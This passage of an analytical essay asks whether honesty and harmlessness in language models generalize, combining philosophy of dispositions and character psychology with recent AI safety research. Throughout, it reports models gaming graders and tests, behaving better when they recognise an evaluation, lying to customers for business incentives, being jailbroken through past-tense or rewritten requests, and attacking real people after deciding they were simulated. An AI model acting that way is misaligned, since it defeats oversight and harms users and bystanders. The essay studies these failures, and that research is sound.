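The conclusion seems right, but it weakens the domain-adaptation account less than one might expect. In textbook terms, honesty belongs to the task, which relates each situation to the right response. Researchers in domain adaptation distinguish a task from a region of inputs, and they think a program can learn a task in one region and fail at it in another. A model could learn honesty in some regions and not others even if honesty has no shape. The argument does undermine the hope of fully teaching a model honesty by listing domains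 and covering them one by one.

McDowell also has an account of how people learn values without a complete list. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few cases and talks about why, and the pupil goes on to new cases unaided. This is surprising because examples can fit more than one rule. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who is taught to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1000, then continues with 1004 and 1008. Everything up to 1000 fitted both the teacher's rule and some other rule.

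Cheese preferences that fitted two different values also left open which value to apply in new cases. McDowell thinks people can extend examples to new cases because they share a human nature and way of life, and so find the same things similar. A language model has no human upbringing, but it has read a great deal about human life. Anthropic's success with a small amount of ethical advice suggests that this background sometimes helps a model extend examples correctly.

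### A fragile glass in packing material

If honesty is a disposition, a lie doesn't automatically show that it is missing. It would on the simplest account of dispositions, on which a glass is fragile if and only if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a counterexample from Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird, in which a glass protected by packing material wouldn't break if struck but still seems fragile. Johnston calls the packing a masker. According to *On Dispositional Masks*, the packing masks the disposition even if nobody ever drops the glass.

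Tests can also suggest a disposition that isn't there. David Lewis imagined a styrofoam dish that makes a distinctive sound when struck. Someone nearby who hates styrofoam hears the sound and tears the dish apart, so the dish breaks when struck even though it isn't fragile. Something similar may have happened when two Claude models returned empty messages to harmful requests in rewritten text, since the researchers thought the provider's filter was responsible.

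In another example, a dead electrical wire is attached to a device that makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it. Anyone who tests the wire will find it live. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would be just as hard to assess.

The most direct way to tell a masked disposition from a missing one is to remove the suspected mask without teaching the model anything new. Llama gave far fewer harmful answers when it first restated rewritten requests in plain English, even without extra examples of refusal, so its disposition to refuse seems to have been masked. Restoring the refusal signal during tool calls was less successful. Most models still made most of their unsafe calls, which may mean that the disposition was missing or that the researchers hadn't found the mask.

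The past-tense failures are harder to classify. GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped answering harmful questions about the past after training on hundreds of refusals. We would expect this if the model had lacked a disposition to refuse such questions, but training can also remove an obstacle to a disposition that a model already has.

It may matter whether the obstacle is inside or outside the model. The philosopher Sungho Choi argues that only something external can mask a disposition. If a glass had a built-in property that would always stop it from breaking, he would say it wasn't fragile. Several philosophers disagree. On Choi's view, a user's role-play prompt could mask a model's honesty, but a model with a weakness in its weights would lack the disposition to be honest in the conditions where that weakness made it dishonest.

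A reason to lie also can't count as a mask for honesty, because it tests honesty the way a blow tests whether a glass is fragile. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied to customers in about half of cases when it had a business incentive, and its defenders can't excuse this by saying that the incentive masked its honesty. A failure to understand a request in Twi is a much better excuse, because it isn't a reason to lie.

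Without restrictions like this, "the model is honest unless something masks its honesty" is impossible to refute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the same worry about saying that a glass would break "other things being equal". If that phrase excludes everything that might prevent breaking, the claim means only that the glass would break unless it didn't. Someone who blames a mask should therefore name it before the test and predict that the good conduct will return once the mask is gone.

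David Manley and Ryan Wasserman propose that an object has a disposition if it would show it in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. An object can therefore have a disposition and sometimes fail to show it, but there is a limit to how often. Dispositions also come in degrees on this view, so one glass can be more fragile than another. GPT-4o answered more than half of harmful requests phrased in the past tense at the first attempt, which makes it hard to say that it was disposed to refuse them.

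The difficulty is deciding which cases to include and how much weight each deserves. A model will look more honest on a test of ordinary questions than on one made up entirely of tricks. Testers have to make these choices before they see the results, or they can get whatever proportion of honest answers they like.

### Thousands of chances to cheat

Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May faced this sampling problem when they studied children's honesty. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), they reported giving thousands of schoolchildren many different opportunities to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, they secretly copied the children's answers, then returned the papers with an answer key for the children to mark their own work. They compared the papers with the copies to see who had changed an answer. Another test asked children to mark small circles with their eyes shut, which was so difficult that a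 very good score meant they had peeked. Other tests gave them a chance to keep coins from a puzzle box or to lie about whether they had cheated.

Hartshorne and May found low correlations between children's cheating on one test and their cheating on another. If honesty were one strong trait, the same children should have cheated on all of them. Later writers usually give the average correlation as about 0.23, and some put it between 0.2 and 0.3. If half the children cheated on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.23 would mean that about 62% of those who cheated on the first also cheated on the second, compared with 38% of those who hadn't. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty was largely a set of specific habits tied to particular situations.

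A low correlation between single tests can still leave room for a general trait. Each test measures some general honesty along with much that is peculiar to the test, such as whether a child cares about puzzles. When we average several tests, the peculiarities tend to cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability R of an average of k tests that correlate with one another at r:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

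For nine tests with an average correlation of 0.23, this is 2.07 / 2.84, or about 0.73. That is the expected correlation between the children's averages on these nine tests and their averages on nine more of the same kind. The exact starting figure doesn't matter much, since a correlation of 0.20 gives 0.69 and 0.30 gives 0.79. The children therefore probably did differ in how honest they were on average.

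A child's average score would still be a poor guide to how the child will act when next tempted. The correlation between the nine-test average and a single new test is √(r × R), or about 0.41, so the average accounts for only 17% of the variation in the new test. Hartshorne and May can therefore be right about single occasions even if their critics are right about average conduct.

Unreliable tests also make a trait look less general than it is. If the true correlation between two kinds of honesty is 0.46, but each test has a reliability of only 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.46 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.23. In 1963 Roger Burton reanalysed Hartshorne and May's data using the more reliable tests. He found some general tendency to be honest or dishonest, although much of the variation still depended on the situation.

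### Local traits and the replies

In the late 1990s the philosophers John Doris and Gilbert Harman used results like these to argue against virtue ethics. Their position, situationism, is that character explains less of what people do than we think, and the situation more. Hurka (2020), in *Virtues and vices*, notes that the features that matter can seem trivial. For a language model, a change from the present tense to the past would be a good example.

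Harman doubted that ordinary character traits exist, while Doris accepted only local ones. A child who copies from an answer key this week may well do it again next week, yet may never steal a coin. On Doris's view, we should credit the child with a trait such as honesty about money, without making any claim about honesty in general. This is the closest philosophical view to the domain-adaptation account, since each local trait covers a familiar kind of situation and may not extend beyond it.

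The psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda replied that a person's behavior can vary between situations in a consistent way. They and their colleagues observed children at a summer camp and found stable patterns of the form "if this happens, then the child does that". One child might be aggressive when an adult gave a warning, and another when a peer approached in a friendly way. The two could have the same average level of aggression but very different personalities.

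Language models seem to have patterns of this kind, and we can study them in the same way. But a stable pattern isn't necessarily a virtue. A child who cheats whenever failure seems likely is quite predictable, and so is a model that refuses commands but answers questions. Mischel and Shoda's reply therefore supports the idea of personality more than the idea of honesty as a disposition.

Some virtue ethicists instead object that the experiments measured the wrong thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider studies of single kinds of behaviour irrelevant to a multi-track disposition, since the researchers don't know why the children acted as they did. A child who keeps a coin from a puzzle box may think it was a prize. Virtue ethicists also regard full virtue as rare, and few would expect to find it in children. Even fairly honest adults have blind spots, such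 as being less than truthful about their family background.

This is a reasonable defence of virtue as an ideal, but it makes virtue hard to identify in practice. If full honesty is rare and depends on reasons that observers can't see, then good behaviour in a few tests is poor evidence that anyone has it. Such a rare trait would be of little help to developers who want to rely on a model's honesty in new situations.

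Some psychologists still treat honesty as a general trait that varies from person to person. Markowitz (2021) describes a "dispositional honesty hypothesis" that personality largely determines whether people deceive, and cites a widely used personality model that combines honesty and humility into one of its main traits.

### The same statistics for language models

Jagadeesh and colleagues, the OpenAI researchers who trained a model on health conversations, also carried out something like Hartshorne and May's analysis. They collected the scores of 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 evaluations of conduct, including deception, cheating at programming, sycophancy and health advice. They checked whether models that ranked high on one evaluation also ranked high on others.

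The average correlation was 0.107, less than half the figure for the children but still more than chance would explain. When the researchers shuffled the scores 10,000 times to remove any real connection, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029.

General ability could explain some of the connection, because a more knowledgeable model may do better on several evaluations without being better behaved. Jagadeesh and colleagues adjusted for scores in science, mathematics and programming, which lowered the average correlation to 0.063. The table shows the Spearman–Brown result for each figure.

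| Group | Average correlation | Reliability of 9 tests | Reliability of 33 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolchildren | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| OpenAI models | 0.107 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| OpenAI models, adjusted for ability | 0.063 | 0.38 | 0.69 |

It would take 23 of OpenAI's evaluations to match the reliability of nine tests of the children. The average of all 33 is a fairly good measure of how these models differ overall but, as with the children, a much weaker guide to the result of any single test. Jagadeesh and colleagues left out one evaluation at a time and predicted the models' ranking on it from the others. The predictions correlated with the real rankings at 0.288 on average, almost exactly the 0.29 that the formula gives for a plain average of 32 tests. They therefore account for about 8% of the variation in the rankings. A developer who wants to know whether a model will commit blackmail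 should therefore test for blackmail, even if the model has done well on everything else.

Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. Here, the first component captured 28.2% of the variation. With so few models, it would capture between 15.3% and 20.8% by chance, so the excess is only about 7 to 13 percentage points. This is weaker evidence of a single underlying trait than the 28.2% figure alone might suggest. Adjusting for ability left the component about the same size, at 28.8%.

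The component was associated with deception, factual accuracy, health advice and harmful sycophancy, among other things, so something connects conduct in quite different subjects. But two evaluations of reward hacking, or cheating to get a high score, did not correlate strongly with each other, so a model can do well on one test and badly on another even when both seem to measure the same fault.

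OpenAI's own evaluation of beneficial traits had a higher average correlation with the other evaluations, at 0.25. Jagadeesh and colleagues take this as a sign that the traits predict conduct broadly. Averaging probably explains much of the difference, because the score combines seven traits. If the traits correlated with one another and with the other evaluations at 0.107, their average would correlate with each other evaluation at about 0.22.

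The sample is also poor, with only thirteen models, many of them successive versions from one company. If OpenAI introduced better training data against both sycophancy and deception in the same year, its later models would do better on both, and the scores would correlate even if the two traits were unrelated. Shuffling the scores doesn't correct for this, because it treats the models as independent. But models from one company may also be unusually alike, which would tend to make the correlations too low. Jagadeesh and colleagues limit their conclusion to this set of models.

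McDowell's theory predicts a stronger relationship than these figures show. He argues that nobody can be fully kind without also being fair, since a kind person has to recognise when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings. He sees the virtues as parts of "a single complex sensitivity". If some of OpenAI's models had much more of this sensitivity than others, they should have done better on nearly every evaluation, and the correlations should have been high.

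But the comparison with the children exaggerates how fragmented the models are. Hartshorne and May's tests were all about honesty, while OpenAI's also covered topics such as medical safety and moral reasoning. A fairer comparison would use only OpenAI's honesty evaluations.

Correlations also depend on differences between individuals. If every child in a school were perfectly honest, the tests would show no correlation, because every child would get the same score. Similarly, if all 13 models almost never committed blackmail, their ranking on blackmail would be mostly noise. A low correlation could therefore mean either that the models have no general disposition or that they all have it to about the same degree.

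Training experiments avoid this problem because they train a model in one area and then look for changes in its behavior in other areas. When OpenAI trained a model only on health, the model also improved in other subjects. This is better evidence of a connection between kinds of good conduct than any of these correlations.

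## Chosen targets, missing feedback and rival traits

Even a model whose good conduct carries over well to new subjects can fail in ways that domain adaptation normally ignores. Some users look for a chat model's weak points, and some chat models behave differently when a conversation looks like a test. A program that sorts kettle reviews has neither problem, because nobody writes reviews to fool it and it works the same way when it is being tested.

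### One failure in a hundred

Suppose a model wrongly answers harmful requests 1% of the time, and each attempt is independent of the others, like the roll of a die. The chance that a user gets at least one harmful answer in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18, or 18%.

After 100 attempts it is 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent. In the past-tense study by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, GPT-4o complied with 57% of requests at the first attempt and with 88% within 20. If each attempt had independently had the same 57% chance of success, GPT-4o would have refused all 20 attempts for only about one request in 21 million (0.43²⁰). It did so for 12 out of 100. It therefore complied easily with some requests and hardly ever with others.

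If request i has a probability pᵢ of failing at each attempt, the share of requests that fail at least once in k attempts is

1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ.

For a given average failure rate, this share is highest when every request has the same pᵢ. Clustering therefore helps the developer in this respect, but it also makes it easier for someone who would accept any harmful answer to get one. For example, suppose two models both fail 1% of the time on a list of 100 harmful requests. The first has a 1% chance of failing on each request, while the second always fails on one request and never on the others. Someone who tries one randomly chosen request 20 times has an 18% chance of getting help from the first model and a 1% chance with the second. Someone who would accept any harmful answer can try each request once, which works 63% of the time on the first model and always on the second. They can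 then reuse the request that works on the second model, at least until the developer finds it.

The average also depends on which requests the developer counts. Suppose one harmful request in a thousand is in the past tense, and a model fails on 57% of those and 1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is 1.06%, so the problem would barely show up in a test on ordinary traffic. A user who has read about the past-tense weakness would still succeed more than half the time.

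Ben-David and colleagues' error bound covers this case if we take past-tense requests as the whole target domain. But the developer has to know which domain to measure, and a determined user will pick whichever one the developer missed. Spam filters have the same problem, because spammers rewrite their messages to get through. Harmlessness often has to be judged by the failure rate in the worst domain a user can find, which no sample of past conversations provides.

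### Does ability or good conduct travel further?

Many failures in new domains would be harmless if the model also became incompetent there. The dangerous combination is a model that keeps its abilities and loses its values. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that we should expect this combination from very capable systems. His argument runs roughly as follows:

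1. Many different tasks teach the same general lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, just as the same arithmetic works for apples and for money.
2. Once a system learns those lessons well, its abilities will extend far beyond the tasks it trained on.
3. The lessons leave open what the system is trying to achieve, since good planning serves almost any goal.
4. Nothing comparably strong pulls its goals towards the ones its developers intended.
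5. So when its abilities leap ahead, the good conduct it showed in training may not follow.

Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but when people became intelligent enough to understand this, they didn't make leaving more descendants their goal, and they invented contraception.

The third and fourth steps depend on a difference in feedback. An engineer who is wrong about the strength of steel will build a bridge that falls down, and will learn from it. Not caring whether the bridge is used to invade a neighbouring country brings no such correction, because it doesn't affect whether the bridge stands.

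Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, took the opposite view in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). His case can be put like this:

1. Judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about. Most people can tell that a roof leaks, but far fewer can mend it.
2. In practice, reward models, which learn to make such judgements, tend to be smaller and easier to train than the models that have to do the work.
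3. Human writing is full of information about what people value, so a language model learns a great deal about values before anyone fine-tunes it.
4. A model that understands a new situation well enough to act in it should therefore also be able to judge which actions people would approve of.
5. So its values should extend at least as far as its abilities.

The argument's weak step is from the fourth claim to the fifth, because a model can know what people would approve of without doing it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro often lied to customers even though it knew what they were owed, and Llama helped with harmful role-play requests despite a strong internal signal for harm. Millidge seems right about how far knowledge of values extends, but these models didn't reliably act on it.

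Soares's fourth step is also open to dispute. Developers can supply feedback about values by training on good conduct, and pretraining gives a model a large stock of human characters to draw on. Neither was available in human evolution, which could not expose early humans to documents about the importance of descendants or reward them for explaining their reasons.

The experiments divide fairly neatly between the two arguments. The rewritten-text study is the strongest evidence for Soares's argument. Practice on harmless tasks corrected Llama3-8B's mistakes in the new format but gave it no feedback about harm. The model learned to work in that format but did not reliably refuse harmful requests in it. The tool-use results are similar, since models could use a payment tool well but broke rules they followed in chat.

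The cases that best support Millidge are those where a little training in good conduct had a large effect. Training on three million tokens of ethical advice nearly eliminated misconduct in Anthropic's honeypots, and training on OpenAI's health conversations reduced cheating at programming. Qwen learned to give safe answers in Swahili from training that included no Swahili answers. In each case, the model seems to have already learned much of what it needed, and the training seems to have made it use that knowledge.

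None of these studies involved a model whose abilities leapt ahead in the way Soares has in mind, so they test the feedback argument better than they test his forecast. They do suggest that competence alone doesn't provide feedback about values, and that such feedback can have wide effects when it comes from another source.

### Tests as a domain of their own

Developers give much of their feedback about values in training exercises and tests. If a model can recognise these, "test" and "real use" become two domains, and conduct may fail to transfer between them. The rules "be honest" and "be honest in tests" require the same conduct in every test, so no test result can favour one over the other.

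A model that notices it is being tested is telling the test domain apart from the deployment domain, as Ben-David and colleagues' second classifier did with domains of product reviews. This matters only if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested.

Recent models do consider whether they are being evaluated. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the research. The figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or how often the thought changed what it did.

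Anthropic has looked for that connection inside its models. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far awareness of being tested shaped the model's conduct. A score of 6 or more meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 reached that threshold, but that Anthropic offered little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

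*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on a task that tempts models to cheat. When peralice started the prompt with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. The comparison took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

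If a difference of that size were typical, test scores would be badly misleading. Suppose a model cheats in 7% of the runs that it recognises as tests and 34% of all others, and that it recognises nine tests in ten. Its measured rate is

0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 34% = 9.7%,

but in real use, if it never mistakes its work for a test, it cheats 34% of the time.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation or an incorrect one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The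 gaps between tests and real use were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective.

This may explain peralice's result too. According to the added line, the benchmark measured behaviour, which comes close to naming the objective. A model told only that it is in a test might assume that the goal is to finish the task by any means. On this reading, a model's guess about what the testers want to see changes its conduct more than the knowledge that it is being tested.

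Models can also mistake real life for a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with something that other people's software relies on) against real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

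Given that last finding, "it thought it was only a test" is a poor excuse. The belief looks more like a convenient conclusion than an honest mistake, although the simulations can't show whether the model reached it before or after deciding to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good conduct deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test, because a model that behaves well only to pass tests would do the same.

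### Learning what the grader wants

A model that acts on its guess about what testers want may have learned a value, though not the one its developers intended. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores every answer, so "do whatever earns a high score" fits the training at least as well as "help the user" or "be honest", and it applies in every subject.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking and set out to measure it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a collaboration between OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and similar faults. In one example, they asked a partly trained model for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

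One example of this kind proves little, because a model may distrust what it reads in a prompt, or may act on beliefs about the grader without mentioning them. The researchers therefore changed the beliefs by training:

1. Choose two ways of doing the same thing, such as the two common ways of building a list in Python, a comprehension or a for-loop.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on synthetic documents in which the grader rewards comprehensions and another authority, such as the company's leadership, prefers loops.
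3. Fine-tune a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
4. Give both copies ordinary programming tasks and subtract the second copy's rate of comprehensions from the first's.

The difference is the grader gap. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with the leadership would have a negative gap. The two authorities' opposing preferences matter because a model with only one belief, such as "the grader likes comprehensions", might infer that users like them too.

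The method gave sensible results on models whose tendencies the researchers already knew. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat for reward had an average gap of 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. On short programming tasks, models trained to flatter the user, the grader or the leadership each showed the largest gap for the authority they had been trained to flatter.

The researchers then applied it to OpenAI's o3 at several points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while the gaps between two other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, stayed small. The training had made the model more responsive to graders in particular, not to authority in general.

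Following a grader's taste in Python is harmless, but the same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. In another, it faces bad consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator. Beliefs about the grader made little difference to the honesty of the early version of o3, but a large difference to that of the late version. A model like the late version could score very well on honesty as long as it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

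It is uncertain how general the effect is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce the tendency, or the tendency may depend on something about OpenAI's methods. The o3 versions also had no safety training. Such training might have reduced the gap, or merely taught the model that graders reward honesty.

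### How an unrewarded trait spreads

A trait can spread through reinforcement learning even when nobody rewards it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow a formula for this from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. Let s be how much of a trait an answer shows, and let ω be the factor by which one training step changes the probability of that answer. For traits that are visible in the answer itself, the change in the average level of the trait is

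ΔT = Cov(ω, s).

The covariance is positive when answers that show the trait tend to become more likely, whatever the reason. Suppose half of a model's answers follow a hint from the user, and a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the share of answers that follow the hint rises from 50% to 60%.

A test of the formula used a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. The formula closely tracked this change. A model this small probably benefits more from hints than one that is good at arithmetic,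 so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

The reward in this experiment was accurate but produced sycophancy, because agreeing with the user was correlated with being right. Reward-seeking could spread in the same way. If thinking about the grader leads to slightly higher-scoring answers, every training step will make such thinking more common.

### Should developers broaden the training set?

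The usual advice for improving transfer is to train on more varied data, and this has often worked, as it did with Anthropic's unused tool definitions and the multilingual repairs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make traits more or less common during reinforcement learning. It gives a reason for caution, predicting that more varied training, with total computation held fixed, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

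Suppose a training run has 1,000 rounds, split evenly among its environments. With 10 environments, a habit that works in only one of them gets 100 rounds of practice. With 500 environments, it gets two. A strategy that works everywhere gets 1,000 rounds in both cases, so variety weakens only the narrow habits.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar result with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can become dominant even from a very rare start if training is varied enough. The boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot, so each tenfold drop in the initial probability of reward-seeking requires multiplying the variety by about the same factor. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* likewise suggests that a single goal might have an advantage because training reinforces widely useful patterns of thought in more circumstances. These are arguments about what training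 might select, and a toy model leaves out most of what happens in a real one.

The same count also favours honesty, since "tell the truth" and "do what the user actually wants" apply in all 500 environments too. Variety by itself therefore favours general traits over narrow ones, whether they are good or bad. Honesty and reward-seeking are rewarded differently in environments where the grader makes mistakes. If a grader rewards a faked test result in 5% of cases, reward-seeking is rewarded in all 1,000 rounds, but honest work in only 950. Those 50 rounds may have a disproportionate effect. In the fictional shipping world of Baines and colleagues, contrary examples making up 2% of the data overturned most of what the model had learned from the documents.

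The two pieces of advice therefore conflict less than they appear to. Varied subjects, languages and formats should help when the grader can reliably tell good conduct from bad. Adding hundreds of new environments with hastily written graders is riskier, because each one gives the model another chance to learn that it can score well without doing the job. A developer with a fixed budget may do better to check its existing graders than to add environments. Adding scenarios that look like tests may also teach the model to recognize tests.

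This also raises a question about the most encouraging result for broad training, in which Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model for good conduct in 12 subjects and it improved on most outside evaluations. The model may have become more honest, or better at working out what a grader of honesty rewards. Their evaluations can't easily separate the two, because both would raise the scores. The contrastive method could, if someone applied it to that model and its baseline. It would test whether the model tells the truth however the documents describe its grader, or changes its answers to suit the description.
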